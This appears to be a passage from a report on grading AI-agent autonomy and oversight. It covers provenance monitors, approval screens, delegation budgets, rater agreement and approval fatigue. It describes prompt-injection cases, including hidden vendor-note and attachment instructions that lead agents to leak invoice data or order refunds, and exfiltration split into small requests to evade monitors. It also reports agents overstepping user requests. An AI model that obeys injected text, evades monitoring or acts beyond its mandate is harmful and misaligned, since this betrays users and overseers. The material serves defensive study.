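An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that are each within its rights. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that prepares supplier invoices for an auditor. The user has told it to send "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to email that file to the auditor. It has permission to read invoices, create files and email this auditor. The file has an ordinary name, and nothing in the final request shows that it contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

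Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, calls a similar problem "tier laundering". An agent reads a file of passwords once and then sends the contents out in 25 small web requests. Checked separately, the actions look like only one read and some minor network traffic.

Hossain and colleagues address this by tracking where data came from. Their monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, and treats the new file as containing material from all of them. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The gate blocks anything not marked "allowed". In tests, the monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. With the gate, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

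Bahidika suggests counting sensitive reads, changes and outgoing messages over a recent period and requiring approval when the counts get too high. This would be simpler to build, but Bahidika hasn't tested it. A patient attacker could also spread the messages over a longer period than the monitor covers.

When assigning a level, the assessor can define some classes of action by their result. If an agent can read customer records and send email without approval, it can disclose customer records without approval, whether or not anyone meant to grant that right. The assessor should therefore enter "disclose customer data: act and report" in the table. The assessor must still judge which results to list, and no list will include every harmful combination. The monitor could flag the invoice file only because the user had ruled out sending more than the totals.

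### Advice and approval without checking

If the company takes away the payments agent's right to release payments, the agent drafts each payment and a clerk releases it, so the agent's level falls from "act and report" to "propose". If the clerk releases every draft unread, the same money goes to the same suppliers as before.

*AI-GRACE* recognises that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the agent takes no action itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the wider point that people and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions even if the model has no direct access to anything. When software does this, the agent's classification is easy to correct. If a script releases every draft at five o'clock, the assessor should trace the draft through to the bank and record the agent's right as acting. A trial with the staff absent would also show this,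 provided it included the script.

The level is harder to judge when it is a person who always follows the advice. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the clerk isn't checking, because nearly all the drafts may be correct. A better test is for the company to plant 20 faulty drafts in a month's work, with a way to stop any that the clerk releases. If the clerk releases 15 of them, the agent is close to paying suppliers on its own, and the assessor could treat its right as "act and report" until the results improve. Someone has to decide how many missed errors justify this, and whether the planted errors were as hard to notice as real ones.

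Consent has the same weakness, since a setting that requires approval can't make anyone read the request. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each approved or rejected 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The table compares three of the four screens they tried.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
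|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The extra information seems to have helped considerably, but it is less certain that arranging it helped further. After adjustment, the arranged screen was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the unarranged one, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

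A rule can therefore specify what an approval screen must show, such as the exact action, the original instructions and the combined effect. An inspector can check this as easily as the approval setting. But the volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen, so a system that may act with approval also needs limits. The assessor also has to judge whether the logged approvals reflect real review. Very fast approvals are suspicious, although a reviewer may need only a few seconds for a familiar payment.

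### Actions that nobody can undo

The ladder of rights puts an agent that renames files without approval at the same level as one that pays suppliers without approval, if both classes of action count as consequential. An administrator can reverse the renaming in a minute, but the company may never recover the payment.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) addresses this by grading agents on two scales. The autonomy scale uses Feng and colleagues' five user roles. The agency scale covers what the agent can perceive and affect, including whether anyone can undo its actions.

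| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only on the text it receives | Summarise an invoice that someone pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Check that the figures add up |
| 3 | Read from outside systems | Look up the matching order |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a draft payment |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Release the payment |

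Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A manager's approval may make a mistaken payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to get back. The payments agent is therefore at agency level 5, but its autonomy differs between small and large payments. Neither scale includes payment size, so the company has to write the limits in euros beside the two grades.

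The best fix is to record, alongside each action right, how reversible that class of action is, and to make actions reversible where possible. One way to make them reversible is what Safin and Balta call "write staging", in which the agent's change stays provisional until someone or something confirms it. The company might hold each payment until six o'clock, so that staff can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves.

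The two scales are separate in principle, but staging can also change the agent's right, so one design change can alter the grade on both. The agent acts by exception if the held payments go out at six unless someone objects, and by consent if they wait for a clerk to confirm them.

People can reasonably disagree about what counts as reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails them to the responsible department. They class the email as reversible, partly because the recipient of a misdirected document can correct the mistake. *Security Autonomy Matrix* takes the opposite view, that nobody can unsend a message. Each view makes sense for the cases it addresses, since a misdirected document may do little harm inside an office but a great deal if it reaches a newspaper.

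The same disagreement arises over payments. By default, Bahidika lets the agent pay a scheduled bill and notify the user, who can then revoke the payment. Darapaneni and colleagues' sample policy sends every payment to a person because payments are irreversible, so the payments agent couldn't release even 50 euros alone. A regulator could settle this by setting a maximum time and cost for undoing an action, but would have to choose both figures.

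### Passing work to other agents

The rule puts delegation at the highest level, which is sometimes wrong. An agent that may ask another program to look up a balance has a right to delegate, but it is less worrying than one that pays suppliers on its own. In Shajari's model, one grant of authority can be wider than another in some respects and narrower in others, so neither ranks higher overall.

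The rule would be better if it dropped "delegate" as a separate step and counted whatever a system can bring about through other systems. If the payments agent can call a program that changes suppliers' bank details without approval, its right over bank details is "act and report", even though that right is set to "none" in its own settings. The World Economic Forum's rule for agents that call other agents would prevent this, and *Security Autonomy Matrix* has a similar rule.

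Darapaneni and colleagues show how this works with three agents that handle citizens' complaints for a revenue department in India. A scanned attachment contains text that people can't see but the model can read, ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment, and a second takes the order as genuine and asks the third to pay. If each agent can pass on only rights it holds itself, the refund fails even if nobody detects the trick, because the second agent has no right to pay. But a genuine refund requested by the same route would also fail, so an official would have to authorise it another way.

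They also calculate how the risk grows with the number of handoffs. If each handoff has a probability *e* of producing a request that exceeds the original authority, the chance of at least one such request in *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. With an invented value of 8 per cent for *e*, the chance is 22.1 per cent for three handoffs and 48.7 per cent for eight. If a check at each handoff blocks 95 per cent of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16 per cent. A further check on the final action, which catches 90 per cent of what remains, lowers it to 0.32 per cent.

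The formula assumes that the handoffs fail independently. An attacker who controls the original document could cause the same failure at every step, so the real benefit may be smaller. The checks also don't stop an agent that misunderstands its task but stays within its rights, which happens in the same model on 34 per cent of tasks with eight handoffs.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a budget that travels with the task and limits the number of handoffs, the total damage the agents could do, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Each limit can only fall as the task moves from one agent to the next. Software can enforce such a budget, but someone has to estimate the possible damage before setting it. Someone also has to judge whether the last agent in the chain is still doing what the person at the start wanted.

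### Which boundaries can an inspector check?

Action rights can separate one level from another, but people must still decide which actions matter, how large a limit should be and how hard an action is to undo. Once those decisions are written into the rule, an inspector can do most of the remaining work using settings, logs and trials.

Across the five fields, the boundaries that an inspector can check mostly depend on whether something happens without a person's approval, or on a number fixed in advance. Those that need judgement depend on someone's intention or on how much an effect matters. In the table, "mixed" means that an inspector can check part of the test but has to judge the rest.

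| Field | Boundary | What separates the two sides | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA 1B and 2A | Whether the system can make decisions, though the wording overlaps for systems that act on a pilot's decision | Mixed |
| Aviation | EASA 2A and 2B | Whether tasks can change hands in flight, and whether the pilot and system share an understanding of the situation | Mixed |
| Aviation | EASA 2B and 3A | Whether the user can intervene in every decision, and whether their oversight is "limited" | Mixed |
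| Nuclear power | NRC operation by consent and by exception | Whether the next startup sequence begins without authorisation | Checkable |
| Nuclear power | NRC AI Levels 1 and 2 | Whether the output could affect the plant's safety, security or control | Judged |
| Nuclear power | Ordinary plants and self-reliant-mitigation facilities | Whether the plant stays safe in an accident without human action | Mixed |
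| Driving | SAE Levels 1 and 2 | Whether the system controls both steering and speed | Checkable |
| Driving | SAE Levels 2 and 3 | Whether the maker intends the driver to watch the road | Judged |
| Driving | SAE Levels 3 and 4 | Whether the maker intends a person to perform the fallback | Judged |
| Finance | Advised and discretionary services | Whether the client approves each purchase, though standing instructions can be unclear | Mixed |
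| Finance | Automatic orders and orders that need individual authorisation | Whether the order exceeds a preset limit | Checkable |
| AI agents | A2 and A3 in the scale of Zheng and colleagues | Whether the agent carries out steps itself | Checkable |
| AI agents | A3 and A4 in the same scale | Whether each action has approval, is reversible or comes with another way to limit the damage | Mixed |
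| AI agents | Levels 3 and 4 in Feng and colleagues' test | How much help the agent needs to reach a passing score that someone has chosen | Mixed |
| AI agents | IMDA approval for significant steps and for critical steps only | Whether the agent asks before a given step, and which steps count as significant or critical | Mixed |

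## Do different assessors give the same system the same level?

If assessors can use settings, logs and trials to tell which side of a boundary a system is on, they should usually agree. Researchers can test this by asking several people to grade the same systems separately and comparing the results.

Once a level triggers legal duties, disagreement between assessors can give owners of identical systems different duties. Under the invented rule for the chemical plant, if one assessor puts a controller at level 6 and another puts an identical one at level 7, only the second controller's owner has to pay for fault tests. Owners can also consult several assessors and choose the lowest level. If each assessor independently has a 30 per cent chance of giving the lower level, an owner who consults three has about a 66 per cent chance of getting it from at least one.

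### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two assessors give the same level. This can mislead when most systems are at one level, because the assessors would often agree even if they were guessing. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the assessors would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each level. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

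Suppose two assessors each grade the same 100 systems as "high" or "low".

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First assessor: low | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 86 per cent of the systems. But each calls 90 per cent of them "high", so by chance both would say "high" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "low" 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 82 per cent, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each had called half the systems "high", the same 86 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

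The low figure reflects a real problem. Seventeen of the systems got a "low" grade from at least one assessor, but the assessors agreed on only three of them. If a "low" grade frees the owner from a duty, those 17 are the systems on which agreement matters.

Researchers often describe kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch. On this scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect", according to *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*. A medical paper, *Computer-Assisted Interpretation of the EEG Background Pattern*, uses "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 but notes that no rule is universally accepted. "Substantial" agreement may be enough for a research project but too low for deciding who needs a licence.

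### Three raters and ten agent applications

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers graded ten applications by reading their source code, without running them. All ten use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of AI agents. They include general platforms, such as AutoGen Studio, and more specialised programs, such as Dream Team, which develops software.

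The raters scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The percentages in the table, calculated from their individual scores, show how often any two raters agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. The kappa is Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

| Attribute | What the raters looked for | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
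|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether the agents can only talk, can use set tools, or can run any code | 80% | 71% | 0.30 |
| Environment | Whether the application runs in a protected container, and with what limits | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Whether the exchanges between agents are fixed in advance, limited in number or unlimited | 80% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Whether the agents consult the user always, only about stopping, or never | 87% | 62% | 0.65 |
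| Observability | Whether there is a display for users, only logs, or neither | 67% | 38% | 0.47 |

Kappa for all 50 decisions together was 0.64, higher than the 0.54 average of the five separate figures, because the attributes have different typical scores. Most applications scored "higher" on actions and few did on observability, so the combined figure partly reflects the raters' recognition of that difference. The separate figures are a better guide to how well each criterion works.

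Human involvement had the highest observed agreement, and the raters could determine it mainly from one setting. Observability had the lowest, and the raters had to search the code for logs and displays to assess it. Cihon and colleagues found it hard to separate logs that help developers from information that is meaningful to users. These results are consistent with checkable criteria improving agreement, but ten applications are too few to establish that they do.

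### Why was kappa so low for actions?

Kappa for actions was low mostly because the applications varied so little. The raters matched as often on actions as on environment and orchestration, but 25 of their 30 scores for actions were "higher", which made chance agreement very likely. The sample was also so small that a few scores could change the result. One rater differed from the other two on three applications, and matching them on any two of those would have raised kappa from 0.30 to at least 0.76.

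The criterion is quite precise. According to the appendix, the score depends mainly on a setting that controls whether agents may run code. An application scores "lower" if the developer has turned code execution off, unless the developer has also told the agent to "execute the function", in which case it scores "middle". It scores "higher" in all other cases, including when the developer has left the setting unchanged.

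The setting doesn't cover everything an agent can do. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, which Cihon and colleagues say complicated the review. One rater gave an application called Sibyl System the lowest score for actions, while the other two gave it the highest. Even with a precise rule for the setting, two people who look at different parts of the code could easily reach opposite scores like these.

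The rater who differed on actions was also the only one to disagree in 12 of the 16 split decisions across all five attributes. This suggests that one person applied the instructions differently, which training on practice cases might correct.

Assessors who rely on a precise setting can also agree on a score that misses a difference in supervision. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult the user gets the lowest autonomy score for human involvement. If the developer has given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. Otherwise it waits. The first agent acts by exception and the second by consent, but both get the same score.

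Raters can also agree on a score that departs from their own rule. Cihon and colleagues say that in both Dream Team and another application, GraphRAG, one agent consults a person and the others work without one. Under the rule in the appendix, such mixed cases belong in the middle, but the agreed scores for how the applications involve people put Dream Team at the highest autonomy and GraphRAG at the lowest. All three raters had independently given Dream Team the highest score.

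### General levels and specific questions

Agreement was weaker in two studies that used a general five-level scale. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale to describe how much human involvement a task needs. It runs from H1, where the AI agent does everything, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. At H3 the human and agent are equal partners, and at H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task.

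In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) applied this scale to 20 professionals who each spent 30 minutes on a data-analysis task with an AI agent. Two researchers watched the recordings, read the logs and separately graded how far each person had delegated the work. They gave the same level in ten sessions and adjacent levels in the other ten.

Ma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65, but theirs is quadratic-weighted, which gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-level scale, a one-level difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-level difference. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 0.65 for human involvement in AutoGen applications, which was calculated without partial credit. Calculated the same way, the kappa for the 20 sessions would be about 0.38 if both coders had used all five levels equally often, and lower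 if both had favoured the same few levels.

Partial credit makes sense for studying trends but not for a rule with a threshold. If a duty depends on whether a system is at H2 or H3, it doesn't matter that two assessors were only one level apart. Ma and colleagues use the boundary between H2 and H3 to separate "hands-off" from "hands-on" participants.

Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts to grade 844 work tasks by the human role that would be feasible with current AI. At least two experts graded each task. Even with extra reviews meant to keep the ratings for each task close together, agreement was 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows a different number of raters for each case.

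The experts graded tasks, so they had to imagine more than they would when grading a particular system. One of the tasks is to analyse credit data and financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. One expert might picture a chatbot and another an agent with access to the bank's records. The levels also overlap. An agent that works as an equal partner with a person (H3) may well need that person's input to finish the task (H4).

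Ma and colleagues' two coders agreed much more often when they answered narrower questions about the same 20 sessions. For each of four phases of work, they chose from a short list of strategies. In the review phase, for example, they recorded whether the person checked the output superficially, asked questions about it or gave the agent critical guidance. They agreed on 91 per cent of the 80 decisions (kappa 0.84), including all 20 in the review phase.

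This comparison is useful because the people and sessions were the same, but it is somewhat biased against the five-level scale. The coders had drawn up the strategies from these same sessions and had only two or three to choose from in each phase.

Agreement was highest when assessors classified written preferences. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026, *You Shall Not Pass!*) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, then sorted 1,535 responses into five levels. They went through a fixed series of yes-or-no tests and stopped at the first that applied. The tests included whether the developer refuses all AI help, wants only suggestions, requires approval before the AI proceeds, or keeps a veto. If a response fell between two levels, the researchers could give it a label such as "L3–L4".

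Two researchers separately re-coded the answers in a sample of 67 response sets, and their agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94. When Choudhuri and colleagues included a third set of labels, decided by majority vote of three AI models, alpha was 0.93.

These tests are encouraging because they resemble an assessment of action rights. But the developers' answers made the task easier, since someone who writes "AI can draft the tests, but I approve them" has already said which side of the boundary they want. An assessor of a real system has to find out whether the approval setting blocks the action. Choudhuri and colleagues also adjusted their lists of telling phrases to fit the full set of answers, although one of the two re-coders had no part in developing the method.

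A regulator could use this by having makers fill in a standard form that states, for each class of action, what happens if nobody responds. Assessors would probably agree on the level from the form, but an inspector would still need to run a trial to check whether it was accurate.

### Driving and surgical levels

Manufacturers assign the SAE driving levels, so a study of agreement would have to test whether outsiders can work out the manufacturer's intention from the car and its manual. People already disagree in practice, as Uber and California did over whether Uber's test cars were autonomous.

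Lee and colleagues assigned autonomy levels to 49 FDA-cleared surgical robots but report no figure for agreement on those levels. They placed seven of the robots at Level 2 or 3, whereas they say the FDA describes all cleared systems as having no autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing clinical robots on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far work proceeds without input, and who holds authority. Grading each dimension separately would help assessors find the source of a disagreement, though it wouldn't prevent disagreement.

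### Testing action rights against general descriptions

To test the action-rights rule directly, researchers could have some assessors grade systems by their rights and others grade the same systems by a general description. Suppose they choose 60 AI agents, with similar numbers at each level to keep chance agreement low. They randomly assign assessors to three groups, because anyone who graded the same agent twice might remember the first answer. Every group gets the same settings, logs, manuals and test copies, and uses the same number of levels.

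| Group | Instructions |
|---|---|
| General description | Choose the level whose description fits the agent best |
| Action rights with a published list | Find the strongest right the agent holds over each consequential class on the list |
| Action rights without a list | Decide which classes of action are consequential, then find the strongest right over each |

The third group is there because choosing the classes takes judgement. If only the assessors with a published list agreed much more often than those using general descriptions, most of the benefit would come from the list. If all three groups agreed about equally often, regulators would have to justify action rights on other grounds, such as how easy they are to enforce in software.

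By a rough calculation, if two assessors rated 60 agents with a kappa of about 0.6, the margin of error would be about ±0.15. With ten agents, it would be more than ±0.35. The researchers should also separately count the disagreements that would change someone's legal duties.

Researchers who measure agreement between assessors should set up some of the agents themselves, so that they know the correct levels. For example, they could configure one agent to ask for approval and then continue after ten minutes of silence. If all the assessors recorded "act by consent", their kappa would be perfect but the level would be wrong, because the agent can act without approval.

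## Can people carry out the supervision a level assigns to them?

Even if all assessors agree that an agent acts only with a person's consent, that person may not have time to read its requests. Suppose a payments agent sends a clerk 1,200 requests a day and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Checking them all would take 15 hours, but in a seven-hour day without a break the clerk can check only 560.

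The clerk could get through all 1,200 requests in a day by spending 21 seconds on each. At 45 seconds each, 640 remain at the end of the day. Under action by consent, these wait until the next morning, while under action by exception, the system pays them without the clerk reading them. The company can avoid both outcomes only by hiring more clerks or sending fewer requests for review.

Error rates from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of how many unsafe requests people would approve under each choice. Volunteers approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests with the best screen and 55 per cent with the worst. On a screen that showed the exact action but not the user's instructions or the history, they took a median of 23.4 seconds and approved 43.3 per cent. The table applies these rates to a day with 1,200 requests, 12 of them unsafe.

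| What the company does | Unsafe payments released that day | Payments left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Hires two more clerks, so every request gets a full check | About 3 | None |
| Has one clerk hurry through all 1,200 | 5 to 7 | None |
| Has one clerk check a random 560 and releases the rest | About 8 | None |
| Has one clerk check a random 560 and holds the rest | About 1 | 640, and more each day |
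| Has software pick the 560 riskiest for one clerk, and it misses none of the 12 | About 3 | None |

Good sorting helps as much as two extra clerks here, but someone then has to test the sorting. The estimates are also probably too optimistic, because half of each volunteer's 12 requests were unsafe, whereas a clerk who sees one unsafe request in a hundred has much more reason to expect that the next one is safe.

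### What happens when the automation fails?

Supervisors can lose track of what a system is doing even when they have plenty of time. Researchers call a person's understanding of what is happening "situation awareness" and have tested for decades whether higher levels of automation weaken it.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels divided four jobs between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times.

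People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, they recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions. When the computer selected the option, workload fell and awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated the options together than when either did so alone, which counts against the idea that shared work is a safe middle level.

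Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of people's results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the two orders match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
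|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the person takes over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance in routine work and worsen it when the automation failed. Researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and awareness were mixed. Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of two in which awareness rose with automation.

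Onnasch and colleagues also claim that the losses grow sharply when software moves from analysing information to selecting an action. In six studies that compared these two kinds of system, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. Their explanation is that people who have to choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

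For the vent valve, a controller that forecasts when the pressure will pass the limit stays short of the line, and one that recommends opening the valve halfway crosses it, even though the operator still decides. On EASA's scale, the line falls roughly between 1A and 1B, both of which leave the user with "full" authority. If the claim is right, people can become worse at the job even under a rule that leaves every decision to them.

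The figure of −0.90 deserves some caution because it appears to rest on only two of the six studies, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. A drop is plausible, but two studies are weak evidence for its size.

### Do professionals lose track too?

Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, later doubted how useful levels were for design. One reason was the conflicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he also worried that models of how people process information might not describe operators of complex systems. He proposed more detailed models and research closer to real workplaces. Sheridan was less hopeful. EE World quotes his comment that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

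Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer detail would fix the models. They also objected to the evidence behind the meta-analysis, because only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, routine performance improved with more automation among airline pilots and got worse among military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. It was unrelated to the amount of automation among air traffic controllers and among military personnel working on a futuristic scenario.

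The two researchers then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The help they got from a computerised procedure system ranged from none to a great deal. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

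The defenders answered in a paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure software went on working, and software that helps crews manage faults could easily help with that one. They also point out that:

- the awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open
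- the experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off
- with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference
- the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop at higher levels

The first objection is the strongest. The experiment shows little about what a crew does when the procedure software itself gives a wrong step. But Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably answer that automation in real accidents often works as designed while something around it fails. For example, MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX followed its program, using false data from a sensor.

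| Evidence | Who took part | What they did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kaber | 30 subjects | A simulated control task | The automation |
| Onnasch and colleagues | Mostly students | Mostly laboratory tasks, often several at once | The automation |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Licensed nuclear crews | Realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator | A valve in the plant |

Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they consider the question open for complex work. Regulators therefore have decent evidence that the more work automation does for novices, the worse they perform when it fails. The evidence that this applies to trained crews is much weaker, but regulators have no good grounds for assuming that trained crews are immune. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes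 economic pressure to automate new reactors further, which increases the need for evidence.

### Drivers who watch instead of drive

A driver at SAE Level 2 has the capacity to supervise one car but has trouble staying attentive. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who turn to other tasks are less aware of the situation when automation is on than when they drive manually.

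Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies of Level 2 driving find worse mental workload than in manual driving, while others find about the same workload. Some also find that drivers look away from the road much more often.

Carmakers have tried to make drivers pay attention by using sensors. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared Level 2 systems that seven makers sold around 2017. Most of the systems inferred attention from the driver's hands on the wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Infiniti's system did not seem to react to an inattentive driver.

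Tesla's system had the most stages of warning. After the first message, it pulsed a white border on the display, then sounded escalating beeps, and began to slow the car after about 30 seconds, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels a kilometre. A hand on the wheel also shows only that the driver is there, since someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better test, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

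Cabrall and colleagues sorted the remedies that researchers recommend into six groups. Around 70 per cent or more of the studies they surveyed recommended helping the driver's thinking or making better use of information from the surroundings. Fewer than about 5 per cent suggested avoiding the supervisory role, although Cabrall and colleagues call that a natural starting point. Researchers who study how to support supervisors may be unlikely to propose removing the role, so the number of studies that recommend support is weak evidence that it works.

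### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents have both problems, because they must handle many requests and nearly all of them are harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

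In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers took part in what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Other experiments found higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

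| Study | Bad requests among those each person saw | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in the whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People refused the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest, which is also the situation closest to real work. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and some of Yan's seven actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants approved.

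Yan's participants who approved every action were also quick, spending 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the clerk would finish the 1,200 payments in under three hours, and the approval log would look complete.

Outside the laboratory, many users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

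*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. Experienced users seem to supervise differently, in effect moving from action by consent to action by exception. According to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, 9 per cent of the time compared with 5.

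### Do fewer or better-timed requests help?

Yan's experiment gives little support for the idea that people are more careful when they see fewer prompts. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users saw little more than half as many prompts as the first group, who had to decide on every action, yet they blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, slightly less than the first group's 59.6 per cent.

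A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Each participant then saw 10.9 prompts on average, and the group approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the first group. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

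Timing may matter more than the number of requests. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied long tasks in which the agent normally asks for confirmation only at the end. If the agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30, the user finds out after step 30 and the agent has to redo 26 steps. A check at step 10 would reduce that to six, but checking every step would waste the user's time. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time spent checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work.

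In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them to a single check at the end. This is good evidence that well-placed checks save time. However, the model measures only time, so a regulator would also have to place checks before steps that are hard to undo, even where errors are unlikely.

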